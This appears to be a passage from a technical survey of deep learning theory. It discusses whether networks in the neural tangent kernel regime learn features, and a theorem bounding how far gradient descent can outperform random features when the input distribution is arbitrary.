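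### Does the definition of a feature matter?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* that the last hidden layer of a network in the NTK regime still changes as a whole. They prove that the inner product between the layer's responses to two inputs does not stay constant. They therefore dispute the usual conclusion, based on the shrinking changes in individual hidden units, that such a network learns no features.

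In one experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers was trained on a text dataset. The responses of the last hidden layer moved by a total distance of 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. Dividing by the square root of the width gives a typical change per unit of 0.049 and 0.061. In the lazy regime this change should shrink as the width grows, but here it did not, so these runs are weak evidence about that regime.

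The theoretical point is sound, but its consequences are limited. If each of m units changes by about 1/√m, the layer moves by a distance of order 1, and the inner product also changes by order 1. But the inner product is of order m, and the tangent kernel divides it by m, so the relative change disappears as m grows. K_w and its deeper counterparts already include the collective effect on the output.

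The argument therefore corrects the claim that the lower layers of a lazy network contribute nothing. The results on polynomial degree and Theorem 3.4 still hold, because they only require the kernel to be fixed. St-Arnaud and colleagues also accept that with one hidden layer the features stay random and fixed. Their argument requires at least two hidden layers, with the last kept at a finite width while the others become infinitely wide.

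### Learning under every input distribution

All the gaps between fixed features and trained networks described so far rely on a known input distribution, usually normal or uniform on a sphere. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) shows that some such assumption is necessary. Suppose mini-batch gradient descent can learn every function in some class with labels ±1, whatever the input distribution, using T steps, p parameters and gradients rounded to precision c. Then, for any distribution over targets in the class, a number of random features polynomial in Tp/c² is enough to approximate the target with high probability.

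The proof first shows that a class learnable in this way cannot contain many nearly uncorrelated functions. This implies that a single random feature, drawn from a suitable distribution, has a small but useful correlation with most targets. Boosting then combines many such weak predictors into a strong one.

This theorem refutes only claims that gradient descent has a large advantage over random features on every kind of input. The suitable distribution of features depends on the class of functions and can be very different from a network's own starting weights, so the theorem does not imply that freezing the first layer of a given network will work. The polynomial bound on the number of features is also enormous. The proof gives an exponent of about 24, so 1,000 steps on 1,000 parameters with c = 0.1 lead to a bound of order 10¹⁹² features.

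How finely the gradients are rounded also matters. With sufficiently precise gradients, gradient descent can learn parities, which record whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, under every input distribution, while random features cannot do this efficiently. With coarser gradients, parities are very hard to learn when the bits are uniformly random but much easier when they are biased towards one value. In such cases a trained network can still beat random features by a wide margin, but the theorem does not apply because the network succeeds only on some input distributions.
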